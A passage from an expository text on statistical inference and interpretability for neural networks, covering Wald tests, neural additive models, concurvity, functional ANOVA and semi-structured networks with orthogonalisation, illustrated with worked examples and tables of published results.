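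The last function's partial dependence is U-shaped only because it averages over combinations such as (0, 2), which are absent from the data. The average marginal effect avoids this distortion because it uses only slopes at observed cases. Neither it nor any other summary can distinguish an effect of x₁ from an effect of x₂ with these data. A scatterplot of the two inputs shows which combinations occur, and the analyst can ignore the curve where there are few cases.

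### How often the Wald test finds effects that do not exist

To check the Wald test, McInerney and Burke generated data from networks with known weights. Each network had six independent inputs, of which three or five were relevant, and two, four or six hidden units. For every setting they simulated 1,000 datasets and fitted a network of the correct size with λ = 0.01, starting from ten random sets of weights. At the 5% level, a valid test should find an effect of an irrelevant input in about 5% of datasets. The actual rates for the test of all of an input's weights were:

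| Hidden units | Relevant inputs | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 5.5% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 5 | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| 6 | 5 | 5.3% | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 3 | 48.9% | 32.0% | 29.9% |

The test works well except with six hidden units and three relevant inputs, where it is useless for deciding whether an input matters. The standard errors there are much too small. For one weight of an irrelevant input, the estimated standard error averaged 0.40 at n = 500, but the standard deviation of the weight's estimates across datasets was 1.42. At n = 2,000, the figures were 0.24 and 0.96. A likely reason is that some of the six units are nearly redundant with so few relevant inputs.

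Where the test is valid, it also detects real effects more often than a test of one weight. With two hidden units, five relevant inputs and 500 cases, it detected a relevant input in 99.9% of datasets, while the test of one of that input's weights detected it in 60%.

McInerney and Burke recommend a small ridge penalty and a hidden layer no larger than the input layer. This advice is not strict enough, because the setting that failed had six inputs, six hidden units and a ridge penalty. They also warn that the test performs badly when hidden units outnumber relevant inputs, although four units with three relevant inputs caused no problem in the table. An analyst doesn't know beforehand how many inputs are relevant, so the safest choice is the smallest network that predicts about as well as larger ones. The insurance network has two hidden units and at least four inputs that clearly matter,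 which puts it well within the range where the test worked.

Real data may still be harder than these simulations, because the simulated inputs were independent and the fitted network always had the same form as the one that generated the data.

### Tests for networks that grow with the data

The Wald test assumes that the true relationship is a network of a fixed size, whose weights have true values. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, avoid this assumption by letting the number of hidden units grow with the sample. The network can then approximate any sufficiently smooth function more and more closely, and they test that function instead of the weights. Their test is based on the average squared slope:

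Tⱼ = average of (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

In a linear model, Tⱼ is βⱼ². Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling, so |x| has T = 1 although its average marginal effect in the earlier example was zero. But Tⱼ does not give the direction of an effect, and it can be large when the function oscillates rapidly while its value changes little.

To obtain a p-value, Horel and Giesecke derive the large-sample distribution of the fitted function's error, and from it the distribution of Tⱼ when the true slope is zero everywhere, which is a mixture of chi-square distributions. Unlike the bootstrap, this method needs no refitting, but the fitted function converges slowly to the true one. With eight inputs, halving its error takes roughly 14 times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary regression coefficient.

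They tested the method on 100,000 simulated cases with eight independent inputs between −1 and 1:

Y = 8 + X₁² + X₂X₃ + cos X₄ + exp(X₅X₆) + 0.1X₇ + noise

A network with 25 hidden units gave T = 1.31 for X₁ and T = 0.0101 for X₇, close to the true values of 4/3 and 0.1². For the last input, X₈, which has no effect, T was 0.0000042. The test detected all seven relevant inputs in each of 250 repetitions. A linear regression reliably detected only X₇, because the other inputs' positive and negative slopes cancel.

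Horel and Giesecke computed the limiting distribution in two ways. At the 5% level, one method falsely found an effect of X₈ in 35% of datasets and the other in none. They call the second result perfect, but a 5% test that never gives a false positive is too cautious and may miss weak effects. This would not show up in the simulation, which had very little noise and a lot of data. A further simulation with correlated inputs gave 0.4% false positives, but it left out the difficult case, in which X₈ is correlated with a relevant input.

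The theory also requires one hidden layer of sigmoid units with bounded weights, a smooth true function, and inputs with a continuous distribution that has positive density throughout a box. A yes-or-no input such as smoking violates the last condition, as does an input that is an exact function of another. Horel and Giesecke nevertheless applied the test to 76,247 house sales in California with 68 inputs, including the month of sale, which can take only twelve values. All but four inputs were significant. With so much data, effect sizes were more informative than p-values.

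### Intervals for a single average

Deep ReLU networks need a different theory, which Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018) develop in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*. They let width and depth grow with the sample size and do not require bounded weights. They aim for a valid interval for one quantity chosen in advance, such as the average effect of sending people a catalogue on how much they buy, rather than a test of every input. If there are no unmeasured confounders, this effect is the average change in the expected response when a binary input changes from 0 to 1, which resembles McInerney and Burke's covariate effect for smoking.

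Simply averaging the network's predictions would carry its errors into the result. Farrell and colleagues therefore use a formula that combines two estimated functions, one for the response and one for the probability of receiving the treatment. The remaining error depends roughly on the product of the two functions' errors. With 10,000 cases, errors of 0.1 in both would contribute about 0.01, the same order as the sampling error of an average, 1/√10,000. Each error must shrink faster than n^(−1/4) so that their product becomes negligible relative to the sampling error. The same reasoning can give a standard error for a single coefficient when a network adjusts for the other inputs.

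Farrell and colleagues prove that deep networks can reach this rate if the cases are independent, the responses bounded, the inputs continuous and the true function smooth enough. For a standard fully connected network with d inputs and a true function with s bounded derivatives, their bound on the mean squared error is roughly n^(−s/(s+d)), ignoring logarithms. This bound shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) only if s is greater than d, so a function of ten inputs needs more than ten bounded derivatives.

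Their application had about 150 inputs and 300,000 customers. Inputs with only a few possible values do not count towards d, because one can treat each value separately, but the requirement is still severe. The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss in its class, while gradient descent may stop at a worse one. The validity of such an interval for a deep network therefore depends on assumptions about smoothness and training that nobody can verify from the data.

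## Additive networks: a curve for each input

The previous section's methods summarise an unrestricted network after training. Another approach is to restrict the network beforehand, so that each input's effect is visible in the model itself. An additive network gives every input a small network of its own and adds up the outputs:

η = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

An inverse link then turns η into the prediction, as in a GLM. Statisticians have used this model, called a generalised additive model (GAM), since the 1980s. Each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve that gives one input's contribution to η. If every curve is a straight line, fⱼ(xⱼ) = βⱼxⱼ, the model is a GLM. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) use a neural network for each shape function and call the result a neural additive model (NAM).

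### A curve in place of a number

In the invented hospital model, age had a coefficient of 0.5 per decade. An additive network could replace this coefficient with a subnetwork of two hidden units:

f₁(x₁) = 0.3ReLU(x₁) + 0.5ReLU(x₁ − 2)

Here x₁ is still the number of decades over 50. The curve is flat up to age 50, rises by 0.3 per decade until 70 and by 0.8 per decade after that. With an intercept of −1 and a coefficient of 0.8 for smoking, an 80-year-old smoker has η = −1 + 1.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.77. An 80-year-old non-smoker has η = 0.4 and a probability of 0.60. Ageing from 70 to 80 adds 0.8 to η for both.

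| Property of a coefficient | In an additive model |
|---|---|
| One number per input | Lost, because a curve replaces the number |
| The same for all cases | Partly kept: everyone has the same curve, but the size of a step depends on where it starts |
| Free of interactions | Kept, on the scale of η |
| Identifiable | Kept for centred curves if the inputs are not too closely related, but not for the weights inside a subnetwork |
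| Estimable with a standard error | Kept by classical GAMs, but NAMs offer only the spread between repeated fits |

Nothing else contributes to η, so plots of the curves show the whole model. The partial dependence of η on an input is that input's shape function plus a constant.

### Fitting and centring

A classical GAM builds each curve from basis functions, which are simple curves chosen in advance, such as pieces of cubic polynomials. The model multiplies each basis function by a constant and adds the results. It is therefore a GLM whose inputs are the basis functions, and the constants are ordinary coefficients. Doohan and colleagues describe two ways to estimate them. The older one, backfitting, fits one curve at a time to what the other curves leave unexplained, repeating until the curves stop changing. Modern software instead maximises the likelihood minus a penalty on roughness.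 A third kind of GAM, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds its curves from many small decision trees.

A NAM trains all its subnetworks together by gradient descent. Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU networks had trouble fitting sudden jumps. In a test with 100 evenly spaced input values, each with its own random probability of a "yes", a network of 1,024 ReLU units smoothed over most of the jumps, even after 10,000 passes through the data. They therefore proposed a unit that computes a(e^w(x − b)), so that raising w from 3 to 4 increases the slope from about 20 to about 55.

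The choice of unit affects the interpretation. On intensive care data, NAMs with the new units had much more jagged curves than NAMs with standard units, but the two predicted deaths about equally well. An analyst should therefore be wary of explaining every small jump in a curve.

The formula also does not determine the height of each curve, because adding 10 to f₁ and subtracting 10 from f₂ changes no prediction. The usual remedy is centring, which subtracts each curve's average over the training data and adds it to the intercept. If the hospital data contained four patients aged 50, 60, 70 and 80, the age curve would take the values 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.4, with an average of 0.575. After centring, the value at 80 is 0.825, which is the contribution of being 80 relative to the average patient in these data. With the same curve, the centred value at 80 would be lower in a hospital with older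 patients.

Agarwal and colleagues add that an analyst can delete a centred curve without biasing the predictions. This holds exactly for η but not for probabilities. Suppose an input adds 1 to the log-odds of half the cases and subtracts 1 from the rest, and all other contributions sum to −2 in every case. The average predicted probability is 15.8% with the curve and 11.9% without it.

### Concurvity

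Correlation between inputs makes linear coefficients imprecise. The equivalent problem in an additive model is concurvity, where a curve in one input can closely match a combination of curves in the others. It can occur even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Suppose x₁ takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and x₂ always equals x₁². The correlation is zero, so a linear regression can separate the two coefficients. But an additive model gives the same predictions with f₁ = x₁² and f₂ = 0, with f₁ = 0 and f₂ = x₂, or with any mixture of the two.

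Some techniques used to train NAMs favour certain mixtures over others. One penalises the squared output of each subnetwork. If f₁ = ax₁² and f₂ = (1 − a)x₂, the penalty is proportional to a² + (1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 0.5, so each input gets half the effect. Another technique, feature dropout, switches off whole subnetworks at random during training, which also tends to spread an effect across related inputs.

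The penalty makes the curves more stable, but the data do not support an even split any more than an uneven one. Agarwal and colleagues fit many NAMs and plot their curves together, so that disagreement between them shows where the model is uncertain. If the penalty pushes every fit towards the same split, the curves will agree even though the data cannot separate the inputs.

Concurvity also matters when someone wants to remove an input's influence. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a NAM to records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that it predicted a higher risk of reoffending for Black defendants than for white or Asian ones. They recommend keeping race in the model during training and deleting its curve afterwards, because a model trained without race could pick up the same pattern through correlated inputs. That is sensible, but it is less effective when training spreads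 effects evenly across correlated inputs, because deleting the race curve leaves the part of the pattern that is in the other curves.

### What a visible curve can expose

An additive model can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. A well-known example is the pneumonia model described earlier, which gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) note in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that Caruana and colleagues found this pattern with a GAM. Asthma has its own term in such a model, so anyone who looks through the terms can see its sign. If the term were −0.4, for example, adding asthma would lower a patient's predicted risk of dying from 10% to 7%. In an unrestricted network, the same pattern could be spread over many weights and vary between patients, so a doctor would probably have to suspect it before finding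 it.

The model could not show why the risk was lower. That explanation came from knowledge of how the hospital treated these patients.

Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern in intensive care, where their NAM predicted a lower risk of death for patients with AIDS. Doctors thought this was probably correct. AIDS is treatable compared with other reasons for admission, so a patient admitted for it is less likely to have something more dangerous.

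Another curve showed a sudden drop in predicted risk when a measure of oxygen in the blood was exactly 332, which a linear coefficient could not have shown. The drop came from a fault in the data. Most patients had never had this measurement, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. These patients tended to be healthier, since doctors often skip a test when a patient seems normal.

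Risk also fell slightly at systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is because doctors start stronger treatments at these levels, which is plausible but untested. They warn that no curve shows what would happen if someone lowered a patient's blood pressure.

### Interactions and the loss of unique main effects

An additive model cannot represent exclusive-or, for the same reason that a linear predictor cannot. Analysts often deal with interactions by adding a term for a pair of inputs:

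η = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the main effects and f₁₂ is the interaction. The predictions no longer determine the main effects, because f₁₂ can absorb any part of them. The product of two inputs is the simplest example:

x₁x₂ = (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) + x₁ + x₂ − 1

On the left, there is only an interaction, and both main effects have a slope of 0. On the right, the interaction is a product centred at 1, and both main effects have a slope of 1. Other centres give other slopes, since for any α and β

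x₁x₂ = (x₁ − α)(x₂ − β) + βx₁ + αx₂ − αβ

Rewriting a function can also remove its main effects. The expression x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has main-effect terms and an interaction term, but it equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which has only a product of the shifted inputs and a constant.

Even the type of interaction can be ambiguous. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and the response is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. An analyst could describe this as a pure "and" interaction with no main effects. But "and" also equals x₁ + x₂ minus "or", so another analyst could get the same predictions from two positive main effects and a negative "or" interaction.

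Lengerich and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with functional analysis of variance, which leaves in the interaction only what the main effects cannot explain. For a pair of inputs, the interaction f₁₂ must average zero over x₂ at every value of x₁, and over x₁ at every value of x₂. Each main effect must also average zero.

For a function with finitely many values, they reach this form by moving averages out of the interaction table. With "and", the table has a row of 0 and 0 for x₁ = 0, and a row of 0 and 1 for x₁ = 1. Suppose all four cases are equally common:

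1. The row averages are 0 and 0.5. Moving them to the main effect of x₁ leaves 0 and 0 in one row, and −0.5 and 0.5 in the other.
2. The column averages are now −0.25 and 0.25. Moving them to the main effect of x₂ leaves 0.25 and −0.25 in one row, and −0.25 and 0.25 in the other.
3. The main effect of x₁ still averages 0.25, which moves to the intercept.

The result is 0.25 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) + (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5). For "or", the same procedure gives the same main effects and an interaction of the same size with the opposite sign. Both interactions are versions of exclusive-or. If the cases are not equally common, the averages need weights and the procedure may take several rounds.

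The split therefore depends on the distribution of the data. If the inputs are independent with averages m₁ and m₂, then

x₁x₂ = m₁m₂ + m₂(x₁ − m₁) + m₁(x₂ − m₂) + (x₁ − m₁)(x₂ − m₂)

and the main-effect slope of x₁ is the average of x₂. If x₂ marks smokers, the slope is 0.2 in a town where one person in five smokes, and 0.5 where half do. The average marginal effect behaved in the same way.

Uniqueness also fails if one input determines another, as in the concurvity example. Otherwise, the main practical difficulty is estimating the distribution of the inputs. Lengerich and colleagues tried three options, which were to treat all combinations of inputs as equally common, to use the observed frequencies, and to mix the two. On intensive-care data, the choice changed how one would interpret the risk curve for blood urea, a marker of kidney function, near a value of 50.

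An interaction can be misleading when it includes averages that belong in the main effects. In a model of California house prices that used boosted trees with pairwise interactions, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Moving the averages into the main effects removed this error.

Whether two inputs interact also depends on the link. A product x₁x₂ on the scale of the response can be additive under a logarithmic link, because log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂.

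### How much accuracy additivity costs

Leaving out interactions does not reduce accuracy if the true relationship has none. Agarwal and colleagues compared NAMs with simpler models and with more flexible ones on four datasets. In the table, AUC measures how well a model ranks cases by risk, and a perfect score is 1. For root-mean-square error (RMSE), lower is better.

| Model | Deaths in intensive care (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California house prices (RMSE) | Credit scores (RMSE) |
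|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| Unrestricted deep network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |
| Boosted trees with interactions | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |

For credit scores, the NAM achieves 84% of the deep network's improvement over linear regression. For house prices, it achieves 70%, and its error is 14% higher than the deep network's. Location probably explains part of this gap. The NAM's longitude curve jumps near the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles, but an additive model must apply each jump to every district at that longitude, regardless of latitude.

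Four datasets are too few for a general conclusion. Doohan and colleagues searched the Scopus database for papers that tested both GAMs and neural networks on the same real data. Of 444 papers, 143 met their criteria, with results for 430 datasets. These papers favored the network for 27% of the datasets and the GAM for 19%. They reported no difference for 9% and gave no clear verdict for the rest.

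The review then analysed the reported errors directly. For each dataset, it took the logarithm of the GAM's error divided by the network's, which is positive when the network's error is lower. If the GAM's error is 10% higher, for example, the result is log 1.1 = 0.095. For AUC and R² (the share of variance explained), it used 1 minus the score as the error. A mixed-effects regression related these log ratios to the year, the field, the sample size, the number of inputs and the size of the network. Each paper had its own intercept because results from the same authors tend to be alike.

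Neither model had an overall advantage on any of the three measures. The table gives the estimated differences for 2011, with standard errors in brackets, compared with datasets of at most 350 cases or at most five inputs.

| Dataset | RMSE | AUC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 to 2,800 cases | 0.33 (0.33) | 3.59 (0.27) | 0.52 (0.59) |
| More than 2,800 cases | 0.86 (0.44) | 2.76 (0.24) | 1.03 (1.34) |
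| 5 to 10 inputs | 0.26 (0.23) | −0.08 (0.24) | 0.34 (0.43) |
| More than 10 inputs | 0.35 (0.34) | 2.19 (0.70) | 0.50 (0.82) |

Networks did relatively better with more data and more inputs, but the differences were statistically significant only for AUC. These differences also shrank over time. The estimate of 2.76 for large samples fell by 0.29 a year, which would bring it to zero around 2020. In recent years, neither sample size nor the number of inputs made a significant difference.

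The AUC estimates look too large to take literally. A value of 2.76 means that the ratio of the GAM's error to the network's was 16 times as high in large datasets as in small ones. The regression estimated 22 coefficients from only 37 papers, so a few unusual papers could have strongly influenced the results. When Doohan and colleagues handled missing values differently, the trend for the number of inputs was no longer significant.

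The review also provides little evidence about large networks. Where papers gave the details, the median network had 21 parameters, not counting the input layer, and 70% of networks had one hidden layer. For about 65% of the datasets, the papers did not report enough information to work out the network's size, and few papers described how either model was tuned. The safest conclusion is that GAMs have usually matched the small networks that applied researchers compare them with.

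*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were the two strongest methods for numerical responses. No method led consistently for yes-or-no responses. The study included no black-box models, so its results help an analyst choose between interpretable models but do not measure how much additivity reduces accuracy.

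### Marginal effects inside a transformer

If interactions matter, a model can keep a curve for each input and add an unrestricted network for everything else. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, do this with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Their model, the NAMformer, turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The transformer layers mix the embeddings, while a small separate network turns each unmixed embedding into a curve:

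η = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₖ(xₖ) + h(x₁, …, xₖ)

The transformer's contribution, h, could absorb all the curves, just as a pairwise term can absorb main effects. To prevent this, training randomly drops some terms at each step. When only fⱼ remains, its best prediction of the response under squared error is E[Y | xⱼ], the average response among cases with that value of xⱼ.

This average is not the effect of xⱼ with the other inputs held fixed, although the paper describes marginal effects in those words. In the earlier flu example, the curve for vaccination would slope upwards even though the vaccine lowered the risk in both age groups.

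The theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks. The simulations used a dropout rate of 0.1. With eight inputs and a transformer, each term dropped independently, the chance that only one particular curve remains is 0.9 × 0.1⁸, or about one in 100 million, so this would practically never happen in training. Training drops only the transformer in about 4% of steps, and the curves then have to fit the data jointly, as in an ordinary additive model. The additive curves have the same shape as the separate averages when the inputs are independent, but they can differ when the inputs are correlated.

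In a 2025 preprint of the same work, Thielmann and colleagues tested the curves on simulated data with independent inputs and an interaction equal to the product of all the inputs. With four inputs, the best version of their model recovered the true curves with an average R² of 0.92, compared with 0.65 for a NAM and 0.53 for a GAM. The GAM's low score is surprising, since independent inputs and 25,000 cases should suit it. The simulation does not show which curves the model finds when inputs are correlated.

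The evidence on accuracy is stronger. The table gives mean squared errors (lower is better) on four real datasets. The NAMformer is based on the FT-Transformer.

| Model | California house prices | Munich rents | Diamond prices | House sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 0.288 | 0.747 | 0.066 | 0.267 |
| NAM | 0.306 | 0.735 | 0.069 | 0.451 |
| EBM | 0.195 | 0.703 | 0.023 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network | 0.195 | 0.725 | 0.018 | 0.164 |
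| FT-Transformer | 0.184 | 0.688 | 0.017 | 0.111 |
| NAMformer | 0.173 | 0.668 | 0.022 | 0.148 |

The NAMformer was better than the FT-Transformer on the first two datasets and worse on the others, with an error one third higher for house sales. It was slightly better on all four datasets with yes-or-no responses. For example, its AUC for predicting which adults have high incomes was 0.927, compared with 0.915 for the FT-Transformer. So the added curves do not seem to reduce accuracy much overall.

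The same tests suggest that the apparent loss of accuracy in additive models comes partly from how analysts fit the curves. EBMs predicted better than NAMs on 14 of 15 datasets, although both are additive. On California house prices, the EBM matched the fully connected network, unlike in the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues.

The NAMformer gives no standard errors or significance tests for its curves, which Thielmann and colleagues acknowledge as a disadvantage compared with classical GAMs. Its curves also describe only part of each prediction. In a NAM, the curves add up to η, but the NAMformer also adds the transformer's contribution, and no plot of a single input shows how large that contribution is for a particular case.

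## A linear term beside a neural network

The NAMformer puts a flexible network beside a set of curves. A simpler design puts one beside an ordinary linear predictor:

η = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + h(x₁, …, xₖ)

Here h is the output of a network with hidden layers. It is meant to capture nonlinear effects and interactions while the coefficients keep their usual interpretation. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, calls such models semi-structured and lists uses in several fields, including product recommendation, where they are known as wide and deep learning. A network could learn the linear part by itself, but it is hard to train a deep network to pass an input through unchanged, so a direct connection helps.

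### Why the coefficient is arbitrary

Suppose a single input x goes into both parts, and the fitted model is 2x + g(x). For every x,

2x + g(x) = 5x + (g(x) − 3x)

If the linear coefficient changes from 2 to 5, a flexible network can compensate by producing g(x) − 3x about as easily as g(x). The predictions and the loss stay the same, so the data give no reason to prefer a coefficient of 2 over one of 5 or −40. The fitted value depends on the initial weights and on how quickly the linear term and the network each learn.

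Rügamer used simulated data with known linear coefficients between −2.5 and 2.5 to measure how much a neural network beside the linear term distorts the coefficient estimates. With two hidden layers in the network, the root-mean-square error of the estimates was above 1.5 in most settings, about as large as a typical coefficient.

One solution is to give each input to either the linear predictor or the network, but not both. Tran and colleagues suggest this for their DeepGLM, using the linear predictor for inputs that should have linear effects and the network for the rest. The coefficients are then identifiable, unless the network's inputs determine one of the inputs in the linear predictor. But the model can no longer represent interactions between the two sets of inputs. For example, it can't represent an interaction between smoking and age if smoking is in the linear predictor and age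 is in the network.

### Moving the linear part out of the network

If the linear term and the network need the same inputs, an analyst can make the coefficients unique after training. Rügamer's post-hoc orthogonalisation fits a linear regression to the network's outputs, adds the resulting coefficients to the β's, and subtracts the fitted values from the network's outputs.

Suppose the data contain x = 0, 1 and 2, and two training runs both produce the predictor η = x². The first run ends with a coefficient of 5 and a network that computes x² − 5x. The network's outputs are 0, −4 and −6, and the least-squares line through them has a slope of −3. Moving this slope from the network to the coefficient leaves the predictions unchanged and gives a new coefficient of 5 − 3 = 2. The second run ends with a coefficient of −1 and a network that computes x² + x. Its outputs are 0, 2 and 6, with a slope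 of 3, so the same adjustment gives −1 + 3 = 2.

In general, let X be the table of inputs, including a column of ones for the intercept, and let h be the list of the network's outputs. The new coefficients are

β̃ = β̂ + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀh = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(Xβ̂ + h)

A linear regression of the whole predictor, η, on the inputs would give the expression on the right. So β̃ is the best linear summary of η over the sample, much like the linear surrogate that failed on exclusive-or. Here, though, the model also keeps the part of η that the linear term doesn't capture.

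A summary over the sample changes with the sample, even if the function doesn't. For η = x²:

| Values of x in the sample | Coefficient β̃ | Share of the variance of η due to the linear term |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 92% |
| 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 99% |

With squared error as the loss, β̃ is exactly the ordinary linear regression coefficient, provided that training continues to the minimum and puts no penalty on the β's. At the minimum, the gradient for each coefficient is zero, so the residuals y − η are uncorrelated with every input in the linear part. Regressing η on those inputs therefore gives the same coefficients as regressing y on them. This holds however complicated the network is, even though the network improves the predictions. Under a logit link, or when training stops early, β̃ can differ from the linear regression coefficient.

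*deepregression* (2021), which introduces an R package for these models, uses a simple test with 1,000 observations of y = 2x plus noise and a network that also takes x as input. Linear regression would recover the coefficient of 2 here, so orthogonalisation should too.

The package removes the linear part of the network's output during training rather than afterwards. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) proves that this makes the model's linear term identifiable. Rügamer found that it can also harm the network. Training usually works on small batches. If a batch has fewer cases than the linear term has inputs, a linear regression can match the network's outputs perfectly, so subtracting it leaves nothing. The prediction for one case can also depend on which others are in its batch.

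He compared the two methods on six standard datasets, using curves instead of straight lines for the structured part. Orthogonalising afterwards gave clearly lower errors on four datasets and similar errors on the other two. On the airfoil data, orthogonalising afterwards with a large network gave an error of 14, compared with 113 for orthogonalising during training, 119 for the curves alone and 22 for a network alone.

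Rügamer also fitted a semi-structured model to American flight delays, from a dataset of about 120 million records. Orthogonalisation barely changed most of the curves, but it clearly changed those for scheduled departure and arrival times, because the network had absorbed part of these effects. Before this step, the structured part alone understated them.

A unique coefficient may still describe very little. In the first row of the table above, 0 is the only correct value for the coefficient, yet x determines η completely. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, raise the same problem in credit scoring, where a lender might use the coefficients to explain a refusal that was due to the network. They add three checks to an orthogonalised logistic model. These measure how much of the variation in the log-odds comes from the linear part, how often the linear part alone would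 lead to the same decision, and whether an input's effects in the linear part and the full model have the same sign near each applicant. In their tests on simulated data and eight credit datasets, the model stayed close to logistic regression when the relationship was roughly linear.

### Limiting how fast the network can change

Checks of this kind may reveal that the network dominates, but only after someone has trained it. Splittgerber and colleagues limit the network beforehand. In their LiD-GLM, each input gets a correction that shares its coefficient:

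η = β₀ + β₁(x₁ + ν₁(x)) + … + βₖ(xₖ + νₖ(x))

A network computes the corrections νᵢ, each of which may depend on all the inputs. If all the corrections are zero, the model is a GLM.

The analyst sets an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, L, which is the largest ratio of a change in the corrections to the change in the inputs. With L = 0.5, a change of 1 in the inputs changes the corrections by at most 0.5. The bound limits how fast a correction can change but not how large it can become. It also depends on units, so the inputs need a common scale.

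With one input and a coefficient of 2, a limit of 0.5 keeps the slope of x + ν(x) between 0.5 and 1.5, and the slope of η between 1 and 3. Any limit below 1 keeps the slope of x + ν(x) positive, so the sign of the coefficient matches the sign of η's slope everywhere. The size of the coefficient can still be far from the size of that slope, because a limit of 0.99 allows slopes from 0.02 to 3.98.

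With several inputs, a limit below 1 guarantees only that xᵢ + νᵢ(x) rises with xᵢ when the other inputs stay fixed. It doesn't guarantee this for η or for the prediction, since xᵢ can also enter the corrections to other inputs. Suppose β₁ = 1, β₂ = 10, ν₁ = 0 and ν₂ = −0.5|x₁|, which satisfies L = 0.5. Then

η = β₀ + x₁ + 10x₂ − 5|x₁|

and the slope in x₁ is 6 below zero and −4 above it. If x₁ is symmetric around zero and unrelated to x₂, orthogonalisation leaves its coefficient at 1. An analyst would report a small positive effect when the effect is strong in both directions.

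The corrections can absorb linear effects too, so Splittgerber and colleagues adapt Rügamer's orthogonalisation to their model. This step rescales the corrections, and a limit that held during training may no longer hold for the version that people interpret. They then compute an R² for each input:

Rᵢ² = Var(xᵢ)/Var(xᵢ + νᵢ(x))

R² is the share of the corrected input's variance that comes from the input itself. In the example, x₁ has an R² of 1 because its own correction is zero. So R² measures how much an input is corrected, but not how much it affects the corrections to other inputs.

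### Cars and strokes

Splittgerber and colleagues fitted a LiD-GLM to the fuel economy of 385 cars. In the linear model, a one-standard-deviation increase in horsepower lowers fuel economy by 3.29 miles per gallon. In the LiD-GLM, the coefficient is −2.49. The R² for horsepower is 0.97, so the correction's standard deviation is about 18% of horsepower's. The lowest R² for any input is 0.94. The researchers allowed a Lipschitz constant of up to 0.99, but the fitted network's was 0.52.

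The change in the horsepower coefficient looks large for such a small correction. The cylinder coefficient moved the other way, from −2.46 to −3.0, and the sum of the two changed only from −5.75 to −5.49. Since cars with more cylinders tend to be more powerful, the model has probably just divided a shared effect differently between the two coefficients.

The LiD-GLM also captured an interaction between horsepower and cylinders and predicted better than the linear model. A semi-structured model without the limit predicted slightly better than the LiD-GLM on average, but its accuracy varied more between splits of the data. Orthogonalisation made the coefficients far more stable across the 20 best LiD-GLMs for each split.

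The method suits these data because a linear model of them needs little correction. The best limit lay between 0.65 and 0.9 in all five splits. Data on strokes in 40,849 people were much less linear, and the best limit was near 14. In two of the five splits it was 15, the highest value tested, so the true optimum may be higher. At 14, the guarantee about direction no longer holds. A model with a limit of 1.16 still predicted considerably better than logistic regression, so an analyst could accept some loss of accuracy for a more interpretable model.

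The table shows some coefficients for limits near 14. In one version, training changed only the network, and orthogonalisation adjusted the logistic coefficients afterwards. In the other, training changed both the network and the coefficients.

| Input | Logistic regression | Fixed in training | R² | Free in training | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 1.23 | 1.80 | 0.64 | 4.09 | 0.52 |
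| Ever married | 0.87 | 1.60 | 0.79 | 5.33 | 0.93 |
| BMI | −0.16 | −0.46 | 1.00 | −1.60 | 1.00 |
| Smoking | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.85 | −0.19 | 0.86 |

If the values for hypertension were ordinary coefficients, hypertension would multiply the odds of a stroke by 3.4, 6.0 or 60, depending on the column. Part of the increase is harmless, because logistic coefficients tend to grow when a model predicts better. But the coefficient for smoking changes sign, and marriage has a high R² in the last version even though its coefficient is six times the original. A high R² means that the input needs little correction relative to the new coefficient, which may be far from the one in the GLM.

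BMI has an R² of 1.00 but a clearly curved partial dependence. Splittgerber and colleagues explain this partly by the lack of data at extreme values and partly by the corrections to hypertension, heart disease and marriage, which all vary with BMI. The small example with x₁ and x₂ has the same problem.

### Estimating one coefficient from residuals

Often an analyst needs only one coefficient, such as the effect of a treatment, and wants a network just to adjust for the other inputs. The partially linear model has this form:

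y = θd + g(x) + u

Here d is the treatment, x is the other inputs, and u is noise that has mean zero at every combination of d and x. The network receives x but not d, so it cannot reproduce θd unless x determines d.

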